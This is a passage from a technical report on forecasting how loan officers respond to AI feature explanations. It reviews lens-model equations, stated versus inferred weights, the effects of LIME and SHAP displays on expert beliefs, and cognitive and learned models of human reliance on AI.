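| $R_e$ | Predictability: how closely a weighted sum of the features tracks the correct answers | 0.8 |
| $R_s$ | Consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the features tracks the person's judgments | 0.7 |
| $G$ | Matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.6 |
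| $C$ | The correlation between the two remainders | 0.2 |

In the example, the first term is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336. For the second term, √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6 and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.714, so the term is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.086. The two terms add up to about 0.42.

The equation helps show why a person's judgments are inaccurate. If this officer had better beliefs about the features and $G$ rose to 0.9, achievement would rise to 0.59. If the officer kept the same beliefs but applied them with perfect consistency, $R_s$ would be 1, the second term would vanish, and achievement would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A computer running the officer's rule would therefore do better than the officer, even without whatever knowledge $C$ reflects.

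None of this means that people calculate weighted sums in their heads. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the protocol for a study of doctors, notes that a linear model can predict a doctor's judgments and indicate which facts affected them without describing the doctor's thoughts.

### Knowledge outside the listed features

A positive $C$ means that applicants the officer rates as riskier than the features suggest do tend to turn out riskier. This could be because the officer knows something that isn't in the features, perhaps from an interview or local news about an employer. It could also be because the officer uses the listed features in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, for example by treating a large loan as risky only when income is low.

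To tell these apart, the researcher can add curves and combinations of features to both regressions and recalculate $C$. If it falls to zero, the officer was probably combining listed features. If it stays positive, the researcher can randomly choose which applications officers see as full files and which they see only as feature tables. If $C$ is positive only with the full files, that suggests the officers are using information outside the table.

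A designer also wants to know whether the officer has information that the AI lacks, and the AI may already use complicated combinations. The designer can test this directly by predicting the outcome from the AI's probability, then adding the officer's unaided judgment. If the judgment improves predictions on new cases, the officer knows something the AI does not. This is a simple version of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's test for private information. Small samples make either test unreliable. With 100 cases, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.2, as large as the $C$ in the example.

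Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of only 0.05 across 259 judgment tasks. The average was 0.03 when researchers gave people the feature values and 0.13 when people had to find or infer them, and it was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. In Tucker's equation, with the experts' average predictability (0.74) and consistency (0.83), a $C$ of 0.17 adds about 0.06 to their achievement. Part of this modest gain may come from curved relationships and combinations of features. The overall average may be too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed a $C$ of zero for many experiments that did not report it.

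A feature-importance display cannot show this knowledge because it has bars only for the model's features. If a designer judged officers only by how well their feature weights match the AI's, an officer with valuable outside knowledge could look merely inconsistent.

### People know directions better than weights

Dawes concluded from the research up to 1979 that people, especially experts, are good at choosing relevant variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but poor at combining them. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

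Another comparison suggests that the exact weights matter little. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten variables. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average. Linear models of the students' predictions, built by policy capturing, reached 0.50. Models with random weights, in which researchers chose only the sign of each weight, did about as well, at 0.51, and models with equal weights reached 0.60.

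Dawes knew of one apparent exception, which came from lending. Forty-three loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models of their decisions and about 80% for predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities. A later reanalysis rescaled some very skewed ratios before fitting the models, and most of the models then beat the officers. Incomes and debts are similarly skewed, so anyone applying policy capturing to them should rescale them too.

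Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are consistent with this. Achievement averaged 0.55, consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81. Two weighted sums whose weights have the same signs usually correlate strongly, so the high matching score does not mean that people had the weights nearly right. Applying people's own rules with perfect consistency would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that models of judges outperform the judges.

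Matching fell from 0.88 with two or three features to 0.71 with more, which is discouraging for an eleven-feature loan application. People improved most when researchers told them how the features relate to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the correct answer after each judgment helped. Only 48 of the 259 tasks came from field studies, and most laboratory tasks used uncorrelated features, so the averages may not carry over to a bank. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers instead of 259 from 78, so its averages may differ slightly.

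If loan officers resemble the people in these studies, they will be right more often when they object that a bar points the wrong way than when they object that it is too long. That would also fit the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which people rejected correct predictions over the exact weight of one feature. But the research on linear models did not involve explanations, so a designer would have to check this on past cases.

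### What people assume when they have no opinion

Someone with no opinion about a feature may still have a default expectation about the direction of its effect. Psychologists found one such default by passing a relationship along 32 chains of nine students. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned to predict the height of a matching vertical bar. After 50 training examples, the student predicted more heights without feedback, and those predictions became the training examples for the next student. The first student in each chain was trained on a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

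In 28 of the 32 chains, the relationship turned into a rising line within a few learners, whatever the starting point. Three chains ended with a falling line and one never settled. Chains are useful because the influence of the original examples fades, leaving the expectations that learners share. If every learner combines the examples with the same prior expectations by Bayes' rule, the probability that a late learner adopts a relationship $h$ approaches $p(h)$, its probability before anyone saw any data. In this case, the shared expectation was that more of one thing goes with more of another.

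Bars on a screen have no meaning, whereas officers have real knowledge about loans, which could easily override the default assumption that a higher value of a feature means a higher value of whatever the question asks about. This default matters most for features that officers don't understand, such as an obscure credit index. An officer may apply it to the index, and policy capturing would record a positive weight, just as it would for a considered belief.

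A designer can distinguish a real belief about the index from a general tendency to assume a positive relationship by asking half of the loan officers for the chance of default and the other half for the chance of repayment. A real belief gives opposite signs in the two groups, whereas the general tendency gives a positive sign in both.

### How well stated and inferred weights agree

People can have insight into their decisions, although their stated and inferred weights differed a great deal in the study of glucose monitors. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how they had weighted the attributes. The average correlation between a person's stated and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two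 studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes used just one attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were probably not just working out their weights from their own choices, because other people who saw the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights were less accurate than the participants. But the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which loan officers do not normally do.

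Cash and Oppenheimer found weaker agreement, with average correlations of 0.54 and 0.53 in two sessions. They compared different people's weights for the same attribute, which is a harder test. Morris and colleagues compared the nine attributes within each person, so participants could score fairly well just by knowing what most people care about.

The inferred weights were also less stable than the stated ones. Between sessions a day or two apart, the average correlation was 0.76 for stated weights and 0.47 for inferred weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always followed their first-session preferences, the correlation for inferred weights rose to 0.75. Much of the instability therefore came from inconsistent choices, though weights inferred from 14 choices would not be perfectly stable even for a consistent person.

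Stated weights predicted choices in the other session about 81% of the time, only 2 percentage points less than inferred weights. The researchers took the direction of each person's preferences from the fitted model, which gave the stated weights some advantage.

Both studies concern preferences, where no answer is wrong. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* examines something closer to professional judgment. In it, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had inferred from their decisions.

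### Estimating where a person is likely to be right

A model of someone's decisions can also help determine when that person should rely on the AI. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built such models for people guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants first judged 20 profiles, each with five features, without help from an AI. A program then fitted a decision tree to each participant's answers and turned it into if-then rules, which the participant could correct.

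For a new profile, the program finds the ten most similar past profiles with known incomes, uses the person's rules to predict what they would have answered, and counts how many of those answers would have been right. Closer profiles count for more:

$$CL=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[w_i\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)+(1-w_i)\times 0.5\Bigr],\qquad w_i=\frac{2}{2+d_i}$$

$CL$ is the person's estimated likelihood of being correct, $N$ is 10, $\hat y_i$ is the person's predicted answer to past profile $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $d_i$ is the distance from that profile to the new one. If all ten profiles are at distance 1 and the person's rules give the correct answer for eight, each $w_i$ is ⅔ and the estimate is (8 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓ × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70. The person should then rely on their own answer if the AI is 60% confident.

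Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people, who each judged 20 more profiles. The fitted trees predicted 77.5% of their decisions and the corrected rules 80.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in a pilot study were right about 70% of the time, so always predicting the correct answer would have matched about 70% of decisions, which suggests the rules captured only a little about each person. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method identified which one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

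In the main experiment, with 289 valid participants, the AI was right 70% of the time and people without it 72.1%. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 72.0%. Three ways of using the estimates did better:

- Showing people both estimates side by side gave 75.8%.
- Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, whenever their estimate was higher than the AI's, gave 76.7%.
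- Hiding the prediction in those cases and showing only a LIME explanation gave 75.4%.

All three scores meet the standard for complementary performance. Only the 76.7% score was a statistically significant improvement over the score of the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = .027; p = .078 for the other two). The gains came mainly from participants following fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. The researchers had chosen profiles on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes complementary performance easier to reach.

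The method has two weaknesses for lending. It needs correct answers for similar past cases, and a bank has none for the applicants it rejected. It also models the officer using only the listed features, so it ignores private information and may recommend trusting the AI in exactly the case where the officer knows better. A designer who finds a clearly positive $C$ should therefore be cautious about using such estimates to steer officers towards the AI.

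### When the two sources disagree

Inferred weights are a better guide than stated weights to what people will do without the AI, provided that each person has decided enough cases and the weights predict their decisions on new ones. With only a dozen or so decisions per person, stated weights are nearly as accurate and more stable. Stated beliefs are plausibly also more useful for anticipating objections to an explanation, since an objection usually starts with a belief the person is aware of, but the studies above did not test this.

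Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes comparing stated and inferred weights as involving two attempts to recover a model, one by statistics and one by asking the person. A mismatch may therefore come from a fault in either attempt. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said he sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education. No single set of weights could describe that, whether he stated the weights or a regression estimated them.

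The most efficient way to settle a disagreement between the two sets of weights is to write new cases for which they predict different decisions. Most randomly chosen cases wouldn't help, since the two sets predicted different choices only about 16% of the time in Cash and Oppenheimer's study. After the person decides the new cases, the researcher can show them the result and ask for an explanation. The table lists some common disagreements and what to try.

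| Disagreement | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The officer says a feature matters, but its inferred weight is near zero | It varied too little in the cases, or its effect is curved | Add cases at low, middle and high values |
| The officer says a feature doesn't matter, but its inferred weight is clearly not zero | The officer is unaware of using it, doesn't want to admit it, or infers something else from it | Compare decisions on pairs of cases that differ only in that feature |
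| The two directions are opposite | The officer misread the question, or answered about a general pattern instead of the effect with everything else equal | Ask again about two specific applicants |
| The directions agree, but the sizes differ | Noise in the weights, or stated weights that are too similar | Rely on the direction and a rough order only |
| Neither set predicts new decisions well | The officer uses exceptions or combinations, or decides inconsistently | Repeat some cases to measure consistency, then try if-then rules |

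## Predicting how people will respond to an explanation

The simplest way to predict how loan officers will respond to an explanation is to look for bars that contradict their measured beliefs. This assumes that those beliefs stay fixed, but explanations also change beliefs, some much more than others. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured these changes in two experiments, one with lay people and one with property experts.

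### A confirmed belief that made decisions worse

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. They saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness, and decided whether to invest ten units of money. The investor ended up with twenty units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

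Participants judged ten borrowers alone, then twenty new borrowers with an AI's help, and then the first ten again alone. In the middle stage, one group saw only the AI's predictions, and the other also saw LIME bars for every trait. Nobody learned whether a decision had been right until the end.

| Correct decisions | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
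| Prediction and LIME bars | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The AI alone was right about 69.3% of the time, which was better than either group. The group with the bars did worse than it had without help.

Most of the damage came from one trait, competitiveness. Even before seeing the AI, participants were wary of the most competitive borrowers, investing in 56.3% of them and in 69.5% of the others. The LIME bars confirmed their suspicion by showing high competitiveness as a strong factor against repayment. For some of these borrowers, however, other traits outweighed competitiveness, and the AI predicted that they would repay. Participants who saw the bars overruled 46.5% of these predictions, while those who saw only the prediction overruled 21.2%.

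They decided 53.5% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.9% for the other group. In both groups, the share of correct decisions and the share of overruled predictions add up to about 100%, which suggests that nearly all of these predictions were right and that overruling them was nearly always a mistake. Overall, the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as everyone else (77.4% compared with 79.8%).

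People rejected the prediction because one bar counted against it and confirmed their suspicion. A designer who looked only for bars that contradicted people's beliefs would have missed this problem, because that bar matched what they believed. A forecast therefore has to cover both bars that point the wrong way in the person's view and bars that agree with the person but count against the AI's own prediction.

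### Beliefs that return when the bars disappear

Bauer and colleagues also estimated how much weight participants gave each trait at each stage, using regressions similar to policy capturing. Participants initially gave agreeableness the most weight, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the AI's predictions. While the bars were visible, participants gave it 44.7% less weight. Once the bars were gone, they returned to roughly their original weighting.

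The bars had a different effect when they confirmed what participants already believed. They increased the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240.0% while visible, and the increase was still 148.6% afterwards. For patience, which participants correctly expected the AI to count in a borrower's favour, the increases were 94.6% and 59.4%. Predictions without bars did not significantly change the weights people used afterwards.

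If loan officers respond the same way, they may set aside a contradicted belief while looking at the bars and use it again on the next application they assess alone. A forecast of how they decide with the display can therefore be wrong about how they decide without it.

### Measuring how far experts move

The second experiment measured beliefs directly in 153 German property experts, who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years. The apartments differed in three features: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. Experts used sliders to state how much each feature raised or lowered the price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values, before setting the sliders again.

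Experts who saw SHAP values changed their slider settings by an average of 299 euros, compared with 165 euros for those who saw only predictions and 166 euros for those who saw no AI. Predictions alone had no measurable effect on the size of the changes. People's answers differ by roughly 166 euros when they answer the same question twice, so SHAP values added about 134 euros to the average change.

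To describe the direction of the change, Bauer and colleagues used a simple updating formula:

$$\text{posterior}=a\cdot\text{prior}+(1-a)\cdot\text{explanation}$$

The prior is the expert's belief about a feature before the middle stage, the posterior is the belief afterwards, and the explanation is the average SHAP value shown for that feature. If $a$ is 1, the expert ignores the explanation, and if $a$ is 0, the expert adopts it completely. The regression estimated the two weights separately, so they do not have to add up to 1. The table combines the regression coefficients for each group.

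| What the experts saw | Weight on the prior | Weight on the SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.782 | 0.033 |
| Prediction | 0.755 | 0.116 |
| Prediction and SHAP values | 0.515 | 0.365 |

Neither of the first two groups saw any SHAP values, so their weights in the last column should be close to zero. Their weight on the prior is well below 1, although nobody gave them a reason to change their minds about any feature. Inconsistent slider use probably explains much of that, and it also makes the experts in the third group look more open to persuasion than they were.

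### Confirming and conflicting explanations

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, meaning that the expert and the model agreed on the direction of an effect. This happened in 49.6% of cases. An expert who left a slider at zero would presumably count as contradicted. The researchers also split the beliefs by confidence, treating a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as high.

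| Experts who saw SHAP values | Weight on the prior | Weight on a conflicting SHAP value | Weight on a confirming SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.492 | 0.303 | 0.469 |
| Low confidence | 0.483 | 0.344 | 0.451 |
| High confidence | 0.496 | 0.145 | 0.446 |

Confident experts were as willing as the others to learn from an explanation that agreed with them. They learned less than the others from one that disagreed, giving it about a third of the weight they gave a confirming one. Confidence made almost no difference to the weight experts put on their prior.

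For example, suppose four experts see a SHAP value of +650 euros for a high share of Green voters, which is close to the +652 in the study. Two of them had believed that such a share lowers the price by 200 euros, and two that it raises the price by 200 euros. For the confident expert who had said −200, the forecast is

$$0.496\times(-200)+0.145\times 650\approx -5$$

| New belief, in euros | Had believed −200 | Had believed +200 |
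|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | +127 | +390 |
| High confidence | −5 | +389 |

These forecasts leave out the regression's controls, such as adjustments for each expert and apartment. They also leave out a constant for confirmed beliefs, which is not reliably different from zero. The forecasts are useful for comparing the four experts but not for predicting exact slider settings.

All four experts move towards the explanation. The two who disagreed with it start further away and close a smaller share of the gap, 23% for the confident expert and 38% for the less confident one. The two whose beliefs it confirmed each close 42%.

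Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency of people to accept information more readily when it fits what they already believe. The asymmetry across all beliefs is statistically clear and held under a stricter definition of "confirming". The role of confidence is less certain. The asymmetry was significant among confident beliefs and not among the others, but the difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p ≈ .11, by a rough calculation from the standard errors).

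The behaviour may also be more reasonable than the word "bias" suggests. The experts never found out how accurate the model was, so an expert with good grounds for a belief could sensibly take a bar that contradicted it as a sign that the model was wrong. Whether the expert was biased or sensible makes no difference to a forecast of the behaviour, but it does matter when deciding whether to do anything about it.

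### Effects on decisions without the AI

Finally, the experts priced one more apartment alone. It was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market and no data in the AI's training set. In a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values gave an average price of 3,140 euros per square metre, compared with 5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many Green voters, the average was 6,092 for the SHAP group and 4,600 for the predictions-only group.

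The experts had apparently carried a pattern from Frankfurt and Cologne to a city where it may not hold. The result for the second district is weaker (p < .1), and each expert priced only one apartment. Overall, their prices were no more or less accurate than those of the other groups. Still, if a bank shows its officers bars for consumer loans, they might begin to judge small-business loans differently. The beliefs the bank measured before introducing the display will also go out of date, so it should measure them again after a few months.

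### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

The updating formula predicts what people will believe about a feature, but not how they will interpret a particular case. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) model this in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They assume that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and then compare its explanation with the ones they would give. If the AI's explanation looks like the one they would give for a different answer, they conclude that the AI probably chose that answer.

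In one experiment, participants saw a photo and two possible labels, and guessed which label an image classifier had chosen. One group of 41 saw only the photo, while a second group of 46 also saw a saliency map, which marks the regions that most influenced the classifier. Other participants outlined the regions they considered important for each label.

The model combines these measurements using Bayes' rule:

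$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}}{\sum_{c'}P(c'\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda(1-s_{c'})}}$$

$P(c\mid x)$ is the share of people who expected label $c$ without an explanation. The similarity $s_c$ is 1 if the saliency map $e$ matches the regions people outlined for that label, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. The researchers fitted only $\lambda$, which sets how strongly similarity counts.

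Suppose 70% of people expect the classifier to have said "toaster" and 30% expect "quill". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions people outlined for the toaster and 0.8 to those for the quill. With $\lambda=3$, the two exponential terms are about 0.091 and 0.549, and the forecast for "quill" is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.549}{0.3\times0.549+0.7\times0.091}\approx 0.72$$

The map should therefore raise the share who expect "quill" from 30% to 72%.

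Yang and colleagues tested the model on 89 images, 59 of which the classifier had mislabeled. The model's forecast for each image correlated at 0.86 with the share of participants who guessed the classifier's label correctly. The saliency maps helped mainly when the classifier was wrong, and they made guesses worse on 33 of the 89 images, so a model that assumed explanations always help would have been wrong about those 33.

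Much of the 0.86 probably comes from people's guesses without an explanation. But the full model predicted responses significantly better than those guesses alone (p = .006), so the comparison of maps also contributed.

The method needs human outlines for every image, and Yang and colleagues tested it only with saliency maps. They suggest extending it to tables of features. A designer could try this by asking loan officers which features they would cite for "will repay" and which for "will default", then comparing both lists with the AI's bars. More importantly, participants never saw the classifier's answer, and the model predicts what people think the AI decided. Loan officers see the AI's answer and still have to judge whether it is right.

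### Simulating how people read the bars

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, went a step further and simulated the reasoning itself. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output from five features. Some saw importance bars, which showed only how strongly a feature supported the prediction, and some saw signed bars. The researchers then turned the students' methods into small programs:

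- Some students ignored the explanation, picked out a few features that seemed to separate the two answers, and recalled similar cases.
- Some compared the case with earlier ones, but only on the features with the longest bars.
- Some added up the bars for each answer. Without signs, they first had to guess which answer each bar supported.
- A few looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the values of the features, which is usually a mistake.

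Programs that recall earlier cases give each one a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the current case and on the time $\Delta t$ since the person saw it:

$$S=\frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the program drops a case once the stored memory of it becomes too weak. The probability of an answer is its share of the total weight.

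The main experiment had 335 participants and used three datasets, on incomes, forest types and wine quality. After ten practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output for further cases. The researchers fitted each program to each person's answers, kept the best one, and used the fitted settings to simulate participants. The table gives the share of predictions of the AI's output that were correct.

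| | Signed bars | Importance bars | Never saw bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes: people | 85.8% | 80.1% | 68.4% |
| Incomes: CoAX | 78.9% | 77.4% | 60.5% |
| Forests: people | 94.7% | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| Forests: CoAX | 96.4% | 64.6% | 55.8% |
| Wine: people | 83.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| Wine: CoAX | 80.9% | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the human and simulated group averages. A high correlation is partly expected, because the simulated participants' settings came from the same people. The correlation also does not reflect errors in level, such as the 7.9-point error for incomes without bars.

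The fit to individuals was more modest. With signed bars, CoAX gave an average probability of roughly 73% to the answer a person chose, compared with 65% for the best standard machine-learning model. But CoAX also has more adjustable settings, which the Bayesian information criterion penalises. On this measure, where lower is better, CoAX scored 25.7 with signed bars, worse than two simpler models (21.3 and 22.3). The paper's table marks CoAX as the best for signed bars too, apparently by mistake. CoAX did have the lowest score with importance bars and with no bars, by a small margin.

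The fitted strategies are perhaps the most useful result for a designer. Everyone who saw signed bars seemed to add them up, except those whose answers were best explained by random guessing. People who saw unsigned importance bars split into several groups, and 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted the strategy of ignoring the explanation. Removing the signs therefore makes responses harder to predict.

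### Choosing between accuracy and speed

The same researchers built a second model, CoXAM, which also predicts which strategy a person will choose. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people saw either a list of weights or a small decision tree that approximated the AI as a whole, or a mixture of the two. CoXAM chooses the strategy $s$ with the highest value

$$V(s)=P(\text{correct})-\gamma\,T(s)$$

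where $T(s)$ is the expected time in seconds and $\gamma$ is the price the person puts on each second. Suppose adding up the weights takes 11.1 seconds and is right 73% of the time, while following the tree takes 9.1 seconds and is right 70% of the time. At a price of 0.01 per second, the values are 0.619 and 0.609, so the person adds up the weights. At 0.02, they are 0.508 and 0.518, and the person follows the tree. The times come from the paper, but the accuracies in this example are invented.

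CoXAM's average accuracy closely matched that of 340 participants who predicted the AI's output, with a correlation of 0.91 across twelve conditions and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. The match was weaker when participants had to change one feature to change the AI's answer, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. The simulations again used settings fitted to the same participants.

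Both models have a more basic weakness for this report's loan officers, which is that the formulas don't directly include the officers' beliefs about relevance and mechanism. The researchers chose lay participants and gave many of the AI's answers neutral names such as "Type 1" to limit the influence of prior knowledge. The models therefore simulate people with little knowledge beyond what they learned during the experiment. The first experiment also excluded 165 people, and the second 300, for failing questions about how to read the display.

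The models predict how well people anticipate the AI's output, which the participants could not see, rather than whether people will reach the right answer. Signed bars are bound to help people anticipate the output, since adding the bars up nearly reveals it. The AI was right about incomes 81.3% of the time, so someone who anticipated its output perfectly and always agreed would still be wrong in 18.7% of cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that modelling joint decisions would require a simulated person with two sets of beliefs, one about the AI and one about the correct answers.

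### Learning from past decisions

A bank that has records of its officers' decisions can train a model to predict the next ones. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, do this in two steps. They first estimate how people weight the features without AI, much as in policy capturing. They then estimate how the AI's help shifts those weights. When people see a prediction and its confidence from the start, the model is

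$$P(\text{decide }1)=\sigma\bigl((w+(2y-1)\,c\,\delta)\cdot x\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $x$ contains the features scaled from 0 to 1, and $w$ contains the person's unaided weights. The AI's prediction $y$ is 0 or 1, and $c$ is its confidence. The shift $\delta$ is positive for people who tend to trust the AI and negative for those who tend to distrust it.

Suppose 1 means default, and an officer gives debt a weight of 2 and income a weight of −3. An applicant has a debt value of 0.8 and an income value of 0.3. The officer's score is 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.7, which gives a 67% probability of default. The AI predicts repayment with 90% confidence, and $\delta$ is 0.8 for both features. Each weight falls by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the score falls to about −0.09, and the probability falls to 48%, so the officer now accepts the loan. If the AI had been 60% confident,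 the probability would have been 54%, and the officer would still have rejected the loan.

Li and colleagues tested the approach on decisions about diabetes, and report that it predicted people's choices better than the alternatives they tried, even with little training data. Highlighted features also seemed to redirect attention more in intuitive decision-makers than in reflective ones. But participants saw either a prediction, with or without its confidence, or an explanation without the prediction, so the study did not test a prediction and an explanation together, the combination that most concerns a designer of feature displays.

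A related model does cover that combination. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a small neural network on four inputs: the features, the AI's prediction, the explanation, and the product of each feature and its explanation score. The product lets the network learn that people pay more attention to a feature when the display highlights it. Li and Yin also used the network's forecasts to alter explanations and steer people (see the next section).

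These models need many recorded decisions made with the kind of display whose effect the designer wants to forecast, so they are of little use before a first trial. They can also fail when the display or the mix of applicants changes. Yang and colleagues make this objection to models that learn responses directly from data without representing how people reason. The network gives the same forecast for two officers who see the same application and display, unless the designer adds information about each officer, such as their stated beliefs about direction and their confidence.

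The earlier model from Li and colleagues also treats each decision as independent of previous ones. Bauer and colleagues found that repeated explanations changed how people weighted features, so forecasts based on an officer's first week with a display may be wrong by the tenth week.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Asking a language model to play the loan officer would be cheaper than any of these methods. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this idea on an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The published results give reliance rates for five subjects, such as law and college mathematics, at three levels of expressed certainty.

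Wang and Hu gave the same questions to several open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some models hardly varied their behaviour, and the smallest always chose to look up the answer. Another, Phi 3.5, relied on 83.3% of the least certain mathematics answers, while people relied on 14.6%.

The best model, Mistral Small, missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points on average, whereas assuming no difference would have missed them by 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. A designer might have accepted the 22.5-point error if the model had at least predicted the differences between conditions.

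A model can also rank conditions well but predict the size of the differences between them poorly. The largest model's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human rates, but its predicted differences between subjects were off by 19.6 points.

The test did not include feature explanations, and stronger models may do better. Wang and Hu also had to reconstruct part of the original procedure, and their estimate for new participants assumes each person's choices are independent. Even so, a language model should not stand in for officers until it has predicted how real officers respond to a similar display. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest a more limited role, in which a language model supplies background knowledge and helps a cognitive model choose among strategies.

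### From objections to joint accuracy

None of these models predicts whether an officer with a feature display will decide correctly, so the designer has to add that step, which is possible with past applications whose outcomes are known. The designer first uses officers' stated directions and confidence to mark the applications where the display would give most officers a reason to object. That reason can be a bar that confirms a belief but counts against the AI's prediction. The designer then runs a small pilot to measure how often officers overrule the AI in marked and unmarked cases.

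Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 past applications. The designer marks 25 of its predictions, 9 of which are wrong. Officers in the pilot overrule 40% of the marked predictions and 5% of the rest.

| | Marked | Overruled | Unmarked | Overruled | Total overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 9 | 3.6 | 11 | 0.55 | 4.15 |
| AI right | 16 | 6.4 | 64 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The forecast is 80 + 4.15 − 9.6, or about 75 correct decisions. The officers' beliefs help identify errors, since 36% of the marked predictions are wrong compared with 15% of the others, but the display still makes the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

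Even 15 errors among the 25 marked cases would not be enough. The officers would then correct 6.25 errors and spoil 7.5 right answers, leaving about 79 right answers in total. Their objections to marked predictions would be right 60% of the time, but their occasional objections to unmarked predictions would lose more right answers than those gained.

The designer should write the forecast down before the full experiment and test it on officers and applications that weren't used to make it. The forecast also needs to be more accurate than three simple guesses: that officers always follow the AI, that they always keep their own answer, and that adding the bars to the prediction makes no difference.

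## Choosing an explanation to fit the measured beliefs

After measuring what loan officers believe and forecasting how they will respond to feature bars, a designer has to decide what to show them. Lai and colleagues set out two broad options in 2020. A designer can change people's beliefs so that they can use the explanation, or change the explanation to suit their existing beliefs. The better option depends on whether those beliefs are correct, and on whether the AI is wrong more often when its explanation conflicts with them.

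| What the measurements show | What to try |
|---|---|
| Officers share a correct belief, and predictions that clash with it are usually wrong | Feature bars with the clashes marked |
| Few officers have any belief about the features that drive the predictions | The prediction with its track record, or training beforehand |
| Many officers are confident of something that past loans contradict | An explanation that answers the mistaken belief directly |
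| Officers' own judgments add information to the AI's predictions | A list of what the model did not use, and a way to bring it in |

Several rows can apply to the same officer. For example, an officer may be right about debt, have no opinion about a credit index and be wrong about self-employment. If no row applies, feature bars are of little use and the designer can leave them out.

### Making useful clashes easy to see

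An officer looking at eleven bars has to find the one that points the wrong way and decide whether it matters. The designer can make this easier by marking the bars that clash with the directions most officers expect. But marking bars also encourages the officer to overrule the AI, which helps only if more than half of the predictions with marked bars are wrong.

In the invented forecast for 100 past applications, 25 predictions gave officers a reason to object, but only 9 of those were wrong. Officers who overruled all 25 would correct 9 errors and introduce 16. If the designer marks a prediction only when the clashing bar is one of the two longest, 10 predictions remain, 7 of them wrong. Overruling those 10 would correct 7 errors and introduce 3. Because the designer chose this stricter rule after looking at the outcomes, it needs checking on other applications.

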